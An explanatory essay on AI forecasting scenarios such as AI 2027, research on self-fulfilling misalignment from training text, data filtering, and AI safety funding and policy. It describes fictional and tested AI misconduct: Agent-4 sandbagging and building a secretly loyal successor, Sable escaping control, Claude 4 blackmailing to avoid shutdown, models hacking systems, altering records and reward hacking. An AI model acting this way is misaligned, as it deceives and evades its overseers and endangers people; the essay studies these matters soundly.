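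Daniel Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" was an encouraging precedent for scenario writing. He wrote this year-by-year account of the near future of AI in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He correctly predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips, $100 million training runs, and the rise of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its intermediate steps. Kokotajlo's own team chose these examples and concedes that he also got many things wrong.

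### AI 2027

Kokotajlo later worked at OpenAI, left, and founded the AI Futures Project to produce a sequel, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He wrote it with Eli Lifland, a forecaster; Thomas Larsen, a former MIRI researcher; and Romeo Dean, who studies AI chip production. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote their text to make it more engaging. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025.

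The AI 2027 team wrote its scenario one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. It drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. For 2025 and 2026, it mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. After that, it had to estimate how much AI would speed up AI development. For each step between milestones, it estimated how long the software work would take if only humans did it, then shortened that time to allow for AI's help, so 20 months of work would take two if AI made research ten times as fast.

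| Date in the story | Event at OpenBrain, a fictional American company | Speed of algorithmic progress, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps to automate coding | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Most of the human researchers can no longer contribute usefully | 10 times |
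| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50 times |

In the scenario *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, which keeps the Chinese company DeepCent close behind. Agent-4's training has rewarded success far more than honesty, and it begins to work against its makers. Its overseers notice that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their results on some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been doing those tasks badly on purpose. Somebody leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*. A committee of company and government representatives must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with only circumstantial evidence against it and DeepCent two months behind.

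In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 and wins the trust of officials. The American and Chinese AIs later arrange a sham peace treaty, and in mid-2030 the AI they designed together kills almost everyone with biological weapons. AI Futures Project wrote this ending first because it seemed the most plausible continuation. The team then added a "slowdown" ending, in which humans stay in control, to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. It recommends neither course as a plan, though it thinks slowing down is the better choice.

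The team knew it had reached the difficulty Campbell once described to Vinge, or one very like it. For events from October 2027 on, it wrote, it was guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than people, which is like predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It carried on because it thought that saying only, in the abstract, that the AI would find some way to win would waste much of the project's value. The team solved the problem much as novelists do, with a plot that it admits would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

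The scenario reached readers far outside the field. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, recommended it as a way to notice important questions, while warning that nobody can know the future. US Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, recommended reading it both as a forecast and as speculative fiction that had grown out of the culture of the AI companies.

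### The year in the title

Many readers took the title as the year the team expected superhuman AI. When the scenario came out, the team thought 2027 was the most likely year, but its median dates were later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. One year can be more likely than any other even when more than half the probability falls in later years. The team added a note explaining this in November 2025, seven months after publication.

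In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published the most detailed critique of the timeline model. The model relied on METR's time horizon for software tasks. In some of its simulations, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. Titotal objected that this curve had little support from theory or data and largely determined the model's result.

If each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the last, what AI can do today hardly affects the forecast. When the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many doublings fit into 60 months. Fifteen doublings take about 48 months and 25 take about 56, so an AI that starts with a time horizon a thousand times shorter needs ten more doublings but reaches the same level only about eight months later. If every doubling took six months, those ten would add five years.

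Titotal also found that a widely shared graph of the time horizon did not match the model. The team changed the model in July 2025, which moved its median back by a year and a half. That December, it replaced the graph and acknowledged that it had drawn the original curve incorrectly. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues listed disagreement about the shape of the curve among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons.

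The forecast dates have since moved both later and earlier. News articles reported the later dates, though Lifland and colleagues complained in January 2026 that the articles contained substantial errors. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By November the whole team expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, close to the original story. The team reached this new date from different evidence, so it doesn't show that the 2025 model was right.

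### Checking the story against events

Because the *AI 2027* scenario contains many dated claims, people can check it as the dates pass. Lifland and Kokotajlo did this in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and expressed the result as a pace. For example, if something predicted to take six months took eight, events moved at 75% of the predicted speed.

| Claim in the scenario | What happened |
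|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this value by October 2025 |
| Leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was 0 to 2 months among the top US companies |
| China begins to merge its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of this by August 2026 |

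Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the overall pace for 2025 at about 65%. They grouped the predictions into categories before averaging, because seven of the 15 were about computing power. Without the grouping, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. In July 2026 they raised their overall estimate to about 75% as more data came in.

In August the AI Futures Project estimated that AI progress was moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027, depending on the measures and the method. It judged the scenario's early 2026 section, "Coding Automation", very accurate and its mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", mostly wrong. The scenario's largest error was about public attention, since the survey the project had chosen showed no rise in concern about AI.

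Three months later, Lifland and colleagues wrote that AI's contribution to AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. They based this on METR's assessment of Anthropic. As 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) explains, METR tracked a combined score from many tests and found that Anthropic's models had gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards, 1.9 times as many. METR guessed that AI might account for around 80% of the extra speed. Eighty percent of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, which fits the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. Both the 1.9 and the 80% are uncertain, and under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests, the 1.9 could be anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

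The August and November results can both be right, because one averages many measures and the other concerns a single quantity. The team has been open about its misses, although it is grading its own work. The larger problem is that these checks mostly cover the part of the story that the team built by extending trends. An accurate forecast of OpenAI's revenue is no evidence that the story is right about Agent-4's motives. The team wrote that its forecast was much better grounded through 2026 than afterward, and that the changes it placed in 2027 could plausibly happen five times faster or slower.

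### A takeover story and a role-playing game

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025, uses a story differently. The middle part follows Sable, an AI made by a fictional company called Galvanic. Sable reasons in a form that its makers cannot read. It copies itself beyond the company's control, acquires money and human helpers, and eventually releases an engineered disease. Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers that real events would take a different course, and they claim to know only how those events would end.

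The Sable story is a reply to people who cannot imagine how a program without a body could kill anyone. One possible route is enough for that purpose, even an unlikely one. But each step has to be feasible, and the authors may have overlooked an obstacle. The story also can't support the book's main premise, that an AI trained with present methods would want things that leave no room for people, because the authors gave Sable those wants. Since they don't present the details as predictions, no later event can show that the story was wrong. *AI 2027*, by contrast, gave dates, which made it easier to criticize, and titotal's criticism led to a better model.

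Role-play takes some control of the plot away from the author. "Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play", a 2020 paper by Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox, describes a game in which participants act as the people and organisations that shape AI. They developed it over two years and tested it at more than 30 events, with three to 70 participants each. They wanted to explore possible futures and to train developers and policy professionals to think about the consequences of their decisions. They considered the method promising, though they called their findings preliminary.

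The AI Futures Project's version of the game takes four hours and needs eight to 14 players, according to the group's *About Us* page. Past players include congressional staff, journalists and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The game begins in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. Most games end with superintelligence. Cyberattacks happen every time, Taiwan is sometimes invaded, and a few games escalate to a third world war.

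Such a game can reveal a move that a plan's author had not thought of, because each player looks for ways to win. Its outcomes are much weaker evidence of how often something would happen in reality. China has the stolen model in every game because the organisers start the game at that point. Players also know that they are in a game about superintelligence, and they don't face the real consequences of decisions such as ordering an invasion.

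### What writing it down can expose

The best argument for scenarios is that they reveal gaps in a plan. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* asks people who propose a policy to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and argues that many plans fail this test. A plan to "beat China to AGI", for example, leaves out what the winner does in the year before China catches up. The paper raises a similar doubt about making AI companies legally liable for harm. Liability might prevent some reckless product launches, but in October 2027 of the team's own scenario, it would not help the committee decide what to do about Agent-4.

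The team also found a gap in its own plan while writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause before either has a superhuman coder. It realised that a robust agreement would need technology for checking the other side's compliance, and that much of this technology did not exist. So it revised the earlier part of the story to include a crash programme to develop the technology, and changed its real policy priorities too. A careful memo might have exposed the same gap, but the writer of a memo can list verification as a requirement without saying when the technology must be ready.

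That story became the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026. It is a recommendation rather than a forecast, though the team does try to predict what would follow if governments adopted the plan. In it, the two countries make a deal in 2029, companies make all their AI research public, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. A day after the release, *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) called for rival plans also written as scenarios, arguing that a plan is more likely to contain hidden contradictions if nobody has worked through how it would unfold.

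Scenarios also have drawbacks, some of which the team itself lists. A story follows one path, and it would be awkward to write that the government nationalises a company "with 38% probability". Readers cannot tell which details matter and may spend their time arguing about the ones that don't. Writing a story can also make its authors more confident even though they are still confused about the parts they skipped.

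### The price of detail

Each detail an author adds to a story makes the whole story less likely. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. Even at 95% a step, the chance is only about 60%.

People tend to judge a scenario more likely when it includes more detail, although adding detail can never raise its probability. In a 1983 paper, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second event includes the first, so it cannot be more likely. Yet the average estimate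 was 0.47% for the invasion followed by the suspension, and 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the suspension easier to believe. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy and warned that it makes detailed scenarios seem more convincing than they should.

The 11% is the probability of one exact story, but most readers care about the ending. If four mutually exclusive stories lead to the same ending and each has an 11% chance, the ending has a chance of about 43%. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in *AI 2027* therefore doesn't give the probability of an AI takeover. Yudkowsky has also described a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into many stages and forgetting that success at one stage makes success at the next more likely.

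The number of details in a scenario thus matters less than which ones affect the outcome. Agent-3 and Agent-4, for example, think in strings of numbers that people cannot read. The team wrote that if such systems still reasoned in mostly honest English, the story would be importantly different and more optimistic. The theft of Agent-2 may also affect the outcome, since the committee might vote differently if DeepCent were two years behind.

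Other experiments have tested whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then rated the outcome it had imagined as more likely than the other group did. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues described an invented disease to students. Those who imagined having it with familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who imagined vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. The effect seems to depend on how easy the event is to imagine, so Alexander's lively prose may have made *AI 2027* more persuasive without adding any evidence.

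Expertise only partly protects people from finding a scenario more likely after considering it in detail. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, describes experiments in which experts worked through scenarios for the futures of countries such as Canada. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes rose until they added up to more than 100%. The flexible thinkers who usually forecast best were the most susceptible. These studies used short exercises on elections, illnesses and countries, so a long scenario with footnotes and stated uncertainties might have a weaker or stronger effect.

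A common remedy is to write several stories. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), combines six major uncertainties in different ways to produce five contrasting futures. This makes it harder for readers to fix on a single path, and the office warns that the real future will contain elements of each. But Tetlock's experts also considered several scenarios and still gave each one too much weight. Forecasters can correct for this by making their probabilities add up to 100%, but someone who has just read a gripping story is unlikely to check its probability against the alternatives.

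### Fictional technology that works

David Kirby, who studies science in the cinema, coined the term "diegetic prototype" for a technology that does not yet exist but works within the world of a film's story. In a 2010 article, "The Future Is Now", Kirby argued that such a prototype can persuade a large audience that a technology is needed, workable and benign, and so help to get it built. One of Kirby's examples is the gesture-controlled computer in *Minority Report* (2002). John Underkoffler, who designed it for the film, later co-founded a company to develop a real version.

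*AI 2027* only partly fits Kirby's idea of fictional prototypes. OpenBrain's agents do work inside the story, which gives their specifications and numbers of copies and shows people coming to depend on them. But Kirby's prototypes encourage people to want a technology, whereas Agent-4 is a warning. That warning can fail, because readers may mainly notice that the agents make OpenBrain the most powerful company in the world.

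*AI 2040* fits much better, though it depicts a treaty instead of a machine. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) present the treaty as plausible enough to aim for, and their story shows inspections and public research succeeding. Underkoffler could build the gesture computer and find out whether it worked, but the story can't test whether the treaty would work against governments that want to cheat, because its authors decide how hard those governments try.

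## When AI models learn from stories about AI

The AI Futures Project wrote its scenarios for people. But companies train language models on text from the internet, so the scenarios may also affect the kind of system they describe. The same is true of decades of novels, film summaries, forum arguments and safety papers about dangerous machines. Some researchers suspect that such text makes models behave more like the machines in it, an effect they call self-fulfilling misalignment. The hypothesis has four steps:

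1. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text. Some of that text is about AIs that deceive people or resist being switched off.
2. Good predictions require some grasp of how different characters behave, so the model learns what "an AI" tends to do.
3. In post-training, the company teaches the model to answer users as an AI assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarises a theory of this stage, the persona selection model. Pretraining gives the model many personas, or characters it can play, and post-training picks one and refines it.
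4. In a situation that post-training did not cover, the model falls back on what it learned about AIs in general. If an email says that engineers will shut the AI down at five o'clock, the familiar next scene is that the AI resists.

This can happen even if the model treats the stories as fiction. But the second step could fail if text about harmless software outweighs the fiction, and post-training could erase the pattern before the fourth step.

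### From a forum post to a controlled test

The name comes from *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, a LessWrong post by TurnTrout (2025). TurnTrout is Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher whose earlier work contributed to the theorems about shutdown. Turner warned that training data might make a model more "evil" and better at evading security and monitoring. Turner wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models, then compare remedies on a small scale, and then have a company try them on a large scale.

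In the comments, one reader suggested training a small model on Yudkowsky's writing, or on short stories about misaligned AI, to see whether it got worse. The reply was that similar evidence already existed, and that a better test would sprinkle "doom text" into the pretraining data. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner nevertheless said the idea was still "pretty hypothetical".

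Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the pretraining test in *Alignment Pretraining* by comparing four models. Each was small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

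The researchers then asked the models 4,174 questions, each describing a scenario with a good and a bad option. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from safety blogs, podcasts and textbooks. One question, based on the passage of *AI 2027* in which Agent-4 plans its successor, asks the model whether to build a successor loyal to its developers' goals or one secretly loyal to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the article questions. The textbook questions tested whether the effect would spread to situations the documents didn't cover.

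| Training text | Bad option, article questions | Bad option, textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

(In the last column, the prompt also told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.)

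Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, which extended to the textbook questions. The evidence that ordinary text does harm is weaker. A model guessing at random would choose the bad option half the time, so the ordinary model's 45% shows little preference for either option. The ordinary model also had the strongest bias towards one position in the list. Because Tice and colleagues averaged results over both orders of the options, that bias pulls its score towards 50% and may account for some of the gap between the ordinary and filtered models.

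The third row is harder to explain, because the model that had seen extra bad examples did better after post-training than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove. When they added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the rates rose to between 67% and 74%, and post-training reduced them only to about 42%. More bad text therefore produced a worse model after post-training when it was added late, but not when it was spread throughout training.

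The experiment provides only limited evidence about the effect of fiction. The filter removed technical discussion of AI along with characters such as HAL 9000, so the results don't show which mattered. The synthetic documents also mixed science fiction and film plots with research papers and news articles. When Tice and colleagues tried fiction alone, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, it worked much less well. Most of the text in a story is scenery and plot, and the other documents were closer to the test questions.

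Each model took about 20,000 hours of chip time, so the researchers could not repeat the runs to measure how much the results varied by chance. A model can also score low without the good examples. OLMo 2, a model of similar size from another developer, chose the bad option about 8% of the time under the same prompt after its own post-training.

### Stories about a better AI

Anthropic had a practical reason to study the question, since Claude 4 had threatened to reveal a supervisor's affair in the company's shutdown test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, the behaviour might have generalised from other training, or safety training might not have covered such situations, so that the model fell back on behaviour learned in pretraining. They concluded that the third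 was largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations, whereas in the shutdown test the model acted on its own with software tools.

In a test that tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to sabotage cancer research, the model behaved much better when the prompt called it Claude than when the prompt used another name. This fits the persona theory, because the safety training seems to have attached partly to the Claude character.

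Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change how the model predicted AIs in general would behave. They used a model to write stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. They trained a base model, which has had no post-training, on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary chats. The resulting model misbehaved significantly less than one trained only on the chats, although the stories were not about blackmail.

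Training on a larger set of documents about the constitution, combined with stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories showed an AI handling an ordinary difficult conversation and narrated how it set boundaries or dealt with self-criticism. Kutasov and colleagues do not know whether this emphasis on mental health mattered, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have had the same effect.

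The researchers' most efficient method used conversations they wrote in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice, rather than stories. They had first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing temptations much like those in the tests, which lowered misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons for refusing lowered it to about 3%. Three million tokens of the advice conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of the refusals with reasons, and did better on a broader test of behaviour.

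These results are stronger evidence that safety training had a gap than that science fiction filled it. Good stories could improve a model whatever had caused its bad behaviour, and advice about human dilemmas worked without correcting the image of AI. Kutasov and colleagues did not run the direct test, which would be to train a Claude model without the science fiction. They wrote that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AIs from such stories. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), Anthropic was less cautious in public and said the main cause was internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation.

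### How far the lessons carry

Kutasov and colleagues also checked whether later training would undo the improvement. They trained several versions of a smaller Claude model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and the versions that had been trained on constitution documents kept their advantage. But this reinforcement learning was meant to make the model harmless, whereas companies do much more reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding, where the model is rewarded for getting the right result.

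Evidence from other models is mixed. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two open 32-billion-parameter models on documents explaining the principles the models were supposed to follow, and then on examples of good behaviour. The rate of harmful actions in tests like the blackmail one fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. In the second model, however, training on enough examples with written reasoning worked about as well without the documents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites another 2026 study in which the effects of such documents tended to disappear when the models were trained to reason, with no clear benefit in more realistic tests. A LessWrong post, *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, gives a reason to expect this: after a huge amount of reinforcement learning, a persona may no longer resemble the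 human character whose traits it copies.

Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside models. In its December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues had found the same problem when they trained directly on situations like the test, so the two papers disagree less than they may seem to. They also found that even Claude Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. They do claim that explaining principles carries over better than showing examples, but they measured this on a limited set of tests.

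Events after *Teaching Claude Why* came out in May 2026 favour Lindsey's caution. Opus 4.5 had scored zero on the blackmail tests, and Anthropic used similar training for every later model. But in July 2026 the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to weaknesses in the company's own security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A follow-up to the blackmail study, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, found that agents in simulated workplaces altered records and hid a code change. Much of this behaviour looks more like cutting corners at work than what a machine that fears death would do in a film, so better stories about shutdown might do little to prevent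 it.

The problem could also grow as models improve. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's concern that models may start to see themselves as superhuman AIs, which pretraining text portrays far more negatively than ordinary assistants. Nobody has yet shown that this happens.

### A prophecy that nobody has to believe

Self-fulfilling misalignment resembles the performative claims that sociologists study, except that nobody has to be persuaded. Merton's depositors withdraw their money because they believe the rumour about the bank, and the promoters of membranes had to convince a ministry. A language model can pick up a pattern from a novel that every reader knows is invented, or from a paper by someone trying to prevent the behaviour it describes. The text only has to be in the training data, and its effect seems to depend on how much similar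 text there is and when in training the model sees it.

The forum thread *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* lists predictions that may come true because people act on them, along with others that may come true because models are trained on them. One example of the first kind is "Situational Awareness", a widely read essay that may have encouraged a race between countries. An example of the second is a finding that models trained on documents about reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score, start to do it themselves.

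A warning can therefore have opposite effects on people and on models. *AI 2027* might make officials more careful, while a model trained on it learns to predict that an AI in Agent-4's position will deceive its makers. The effect on models is easier to study because researchers can train two models that differ only in their training text, whereas van Lente could not rerun the history of high-definition television without the promises.

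### Whether to filter the text

Tice and colleagues found that removing stories about dangerous AI from the training data helped, but less than adding good examples. Filtering alone lowered the rate of bad choices from 45% to 31%, adding good examples alone lowered it to 9%, and doing both lowered it to 4%. After post-training, the difference between doing both and only adding good examples was about two percentage points.

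The blocklist also removed a lot of text, 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced by repeating other text. The filtered model's average on standard tests of ability fell by about one point, compared with two to four points for the models with added good examples. Filtering may do more harm by leaving the model ignorant. On a personality test, the filtered model scored worse than the ordinary one for traits such as Machiavellianism, probably because it had learned little about how an AI should behave and answered closer to chance. The documents added to the other models, by contrast, often showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it. A model never trained on text about deceptive AIs would presumably also be less useful to people studying how to catch them.

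A filter can also miss the text that matters. In a 2026 interview with Qureshi for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, the researcher Owain Evans described training a model on harmless facts about somebody's tastes, such as a favourite soup and composer. The model inferred that the person was Adolf Hitler and began to identify as him, although the data would have passed a thorough safety check.

Developers can instead keep the text and change what a model learns from it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes SafeLM, a system that rewrites some unsafe documents as safer narratives and tags harmful ones so that developers can steer the model away from them. *Alignment midtraining for animals* recounts an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat on tasks went on to misbehave more widely. Documents that broke the models' association between cheating and being bad removed the wider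 misbehaviour.

The case for filtering is stronger when the text contains information that would help a model that is already misbehaving. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help the model work out when developers are watching. Good stories would not address this risk, which was the other half of Turner's original worry.

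In the comments on Turner's post, some readers asked what writers should do. One wanted website owners to block the programs that collect training data, while another doubted that self-censorship could make a difference among trillions of tokens. A third expected people to use the idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against anyone who worries about AI, by claiming that worrying is the real danger.

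The evidence gives writers little reason to stop publishing warnings about AI. The warnings are useful to people deciding what to do about AI, and a developer who thinks they are harming a model can add other text to its training data. When Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens of examples of AI behaving well at the end of pretraining, the model did as well after post-training as one that had received eleven times as many tokens throughout pretraining.

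## What these ideas did to research priorities

Nobody can rerun the history of AI safety without the idea of the singularity, so it is hard to say what researchers would have studied instead. Critics argue that they would have paid more attention to the harms AI already causes.

### People, papers and money

The field of AI safety was very small until recently. Organisations devoted to it had the equivalent of about 400 full-time staff in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. Technical research staff doubled from about 300 to 600, while staff doing non-technical work such as policy and advocacy rose from about 100 to 500. These are rough estimates based on lists of organisations. They leave out many people in universities and companies who work on safety without calling it that, and they probably include some people at broader institutes who mostly work on other things.

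The number of research papers has grown faster. In 2019 the three leading machine learning conferences accepted nine papers on AI safety, or 0.3% of their total. In 2026 two of the three accepted 999, or 8.3%. (A language model classified the papers by title and abstract, so the boundaries of the category are imprecise.) Specialised safety organisations or funders were involved in five of the nine papers from 2019, but in only 150 of 954 from 2026. Many of the newcomers presumably didn't need the idea of a singularity to become interested in safety, because chatbots were already misbehaving.

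Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts the foundation's grants at $409 million in 2025. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) gives a total of $412.5 million in grants for studying AI risks from 2012 to 2024. The comparison is loose, because $85 million of the 2025 money came from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient has allocated $1 billion to catastrophic risks for 2026, though not all of it is for AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, grew from $33 million in 2023 to $64 million in 2026.

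Belief in the danger largely decided who paid for this work. US federal agencies have little interest in funding alignment research, according to Transformer, so most organisations in the field turn to donors who worry about what advanced AI could do. The belief had less influence on what researchers did with the money. For example, research on AI systems that resist being switched off, as HAL did, has only a small programme, the Corrigibility Research Fund. Manifund reports that it gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round and has paid another $75,000 in prizes. The total is about a two-thousandth of Coefficient's grants for 2025.

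The donors' wealth increasingly depends on the technology they worry about. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. Some donors work for those companies, and Chen suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Coefficient, also have much of their wealth tied up in AI. In September, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that the next wave of donations was on hold until AI companies listed their shares.

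One commenter on Chen's questions thought a crash might not matter much, since safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. But people who pay for warnings about AI still profit from its success, which is a conflict of interest. Coefficient has tried to limit this conflict with a default policy of giving any shares it acquires in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation.

### From one sentence to an institute

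Politicians took up the fear of extinction quickly in 2023. That March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and the heads of the leading AI companies. Unlike the letter, which called for a step that companies could refuse, the statement proposed no specific measure, so people who disagreed about remedies could sign it and officials could repeat it.

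Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence to the European Parliament that September and proposed a global panel on AI like the one on climate change. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) cites her speech as a sign that the story of catastrophic AI was already shaping policy and creating political "lock-in effects".

The influence of these claims on institutions is easiest to trace in Britain. The government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced models in April 2023, before the statement was published, so the statement did not prompt the first spending. On 26 October the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the statement in a speech announcing an AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce. The statement helped him justify the institute and may have influenced its mission. A week later he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park,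 where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, suggests that such language worked on lawmakers because it confirmed beliefs they had formed from decades of science fiction, from *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot", to the film *Her*. Talk of safety also sounds nonpartisan, unlike talk of corporate power. Salvaggio is a sceptic who has attended many such policy discussions and found the participants sincere. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one person's experience, and the company chiefs' signatures may have impressed lawmakers more than science fiction did.

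The political gains were also less secure than "lock-in" suggests. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that the Center for AI Safety had helped draft and that would have required safety tests for the most advanced models. President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI in January 2025. A month later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, whose remit covered fraud and child sexual abuse as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

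### The charge of crowding out

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments". AGI's promised benefits are so large and vague that they can outweigh any measured cost. One of the institute's examples is Eric Schmidt, who dismissed the climate costs of data centres because he did not expect people to coordinate on climate change and thought AI had a better chance of solving it.

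In the institute's view, warnings of extinction, much like promises of utopia, make AI products look powerful and reduce the policy debate to a choice between speeding up and slowing down. They also give authority to people who understand the technology at the expense of people who understand the places where it is used, such as nurses who want a say in how hospitals adopt AI, or parents who oppose facial recognition in classrooms.

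In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, O'Sullivan contrasts the theoretical victims of superintelligence with real people. Software tracks the movements of Amazon's warehouse workers, and content moderators, many in poorer countries, suffer psychological harm from viewing violent material so that AI systems can learn to filter it. O'Sullivan argues that attention, money and regulation increasingly favour the theoretical victims, and that young researchers follow the money and prestige. The professors Ahmed met, who took grants that freed them from teaching, are a small piece of evidence for this. O'Sullivan doesn't estimate how many researchers changed direction, or what they would otherwise have studied.

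Bareis and colleagues argue explicitly that the public and politicians have limited attention, so attention given to one possible future leaves less for another, or for the present. They support their wider criticism with a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, found by searching two large databases in September 2024. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, investment and politics that any future AI would depend on.

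That is a fair complaint about the papers, but it can't establish that research on catastrophe crowded out other work. The search selected papers for being about catastrophe, so its results don't show whether research on bias or surveillance grew or shrank. It also missed most of the forum posts and reports where safety researchers do much of their arguing, as Bareis and colleagues partly recognise.

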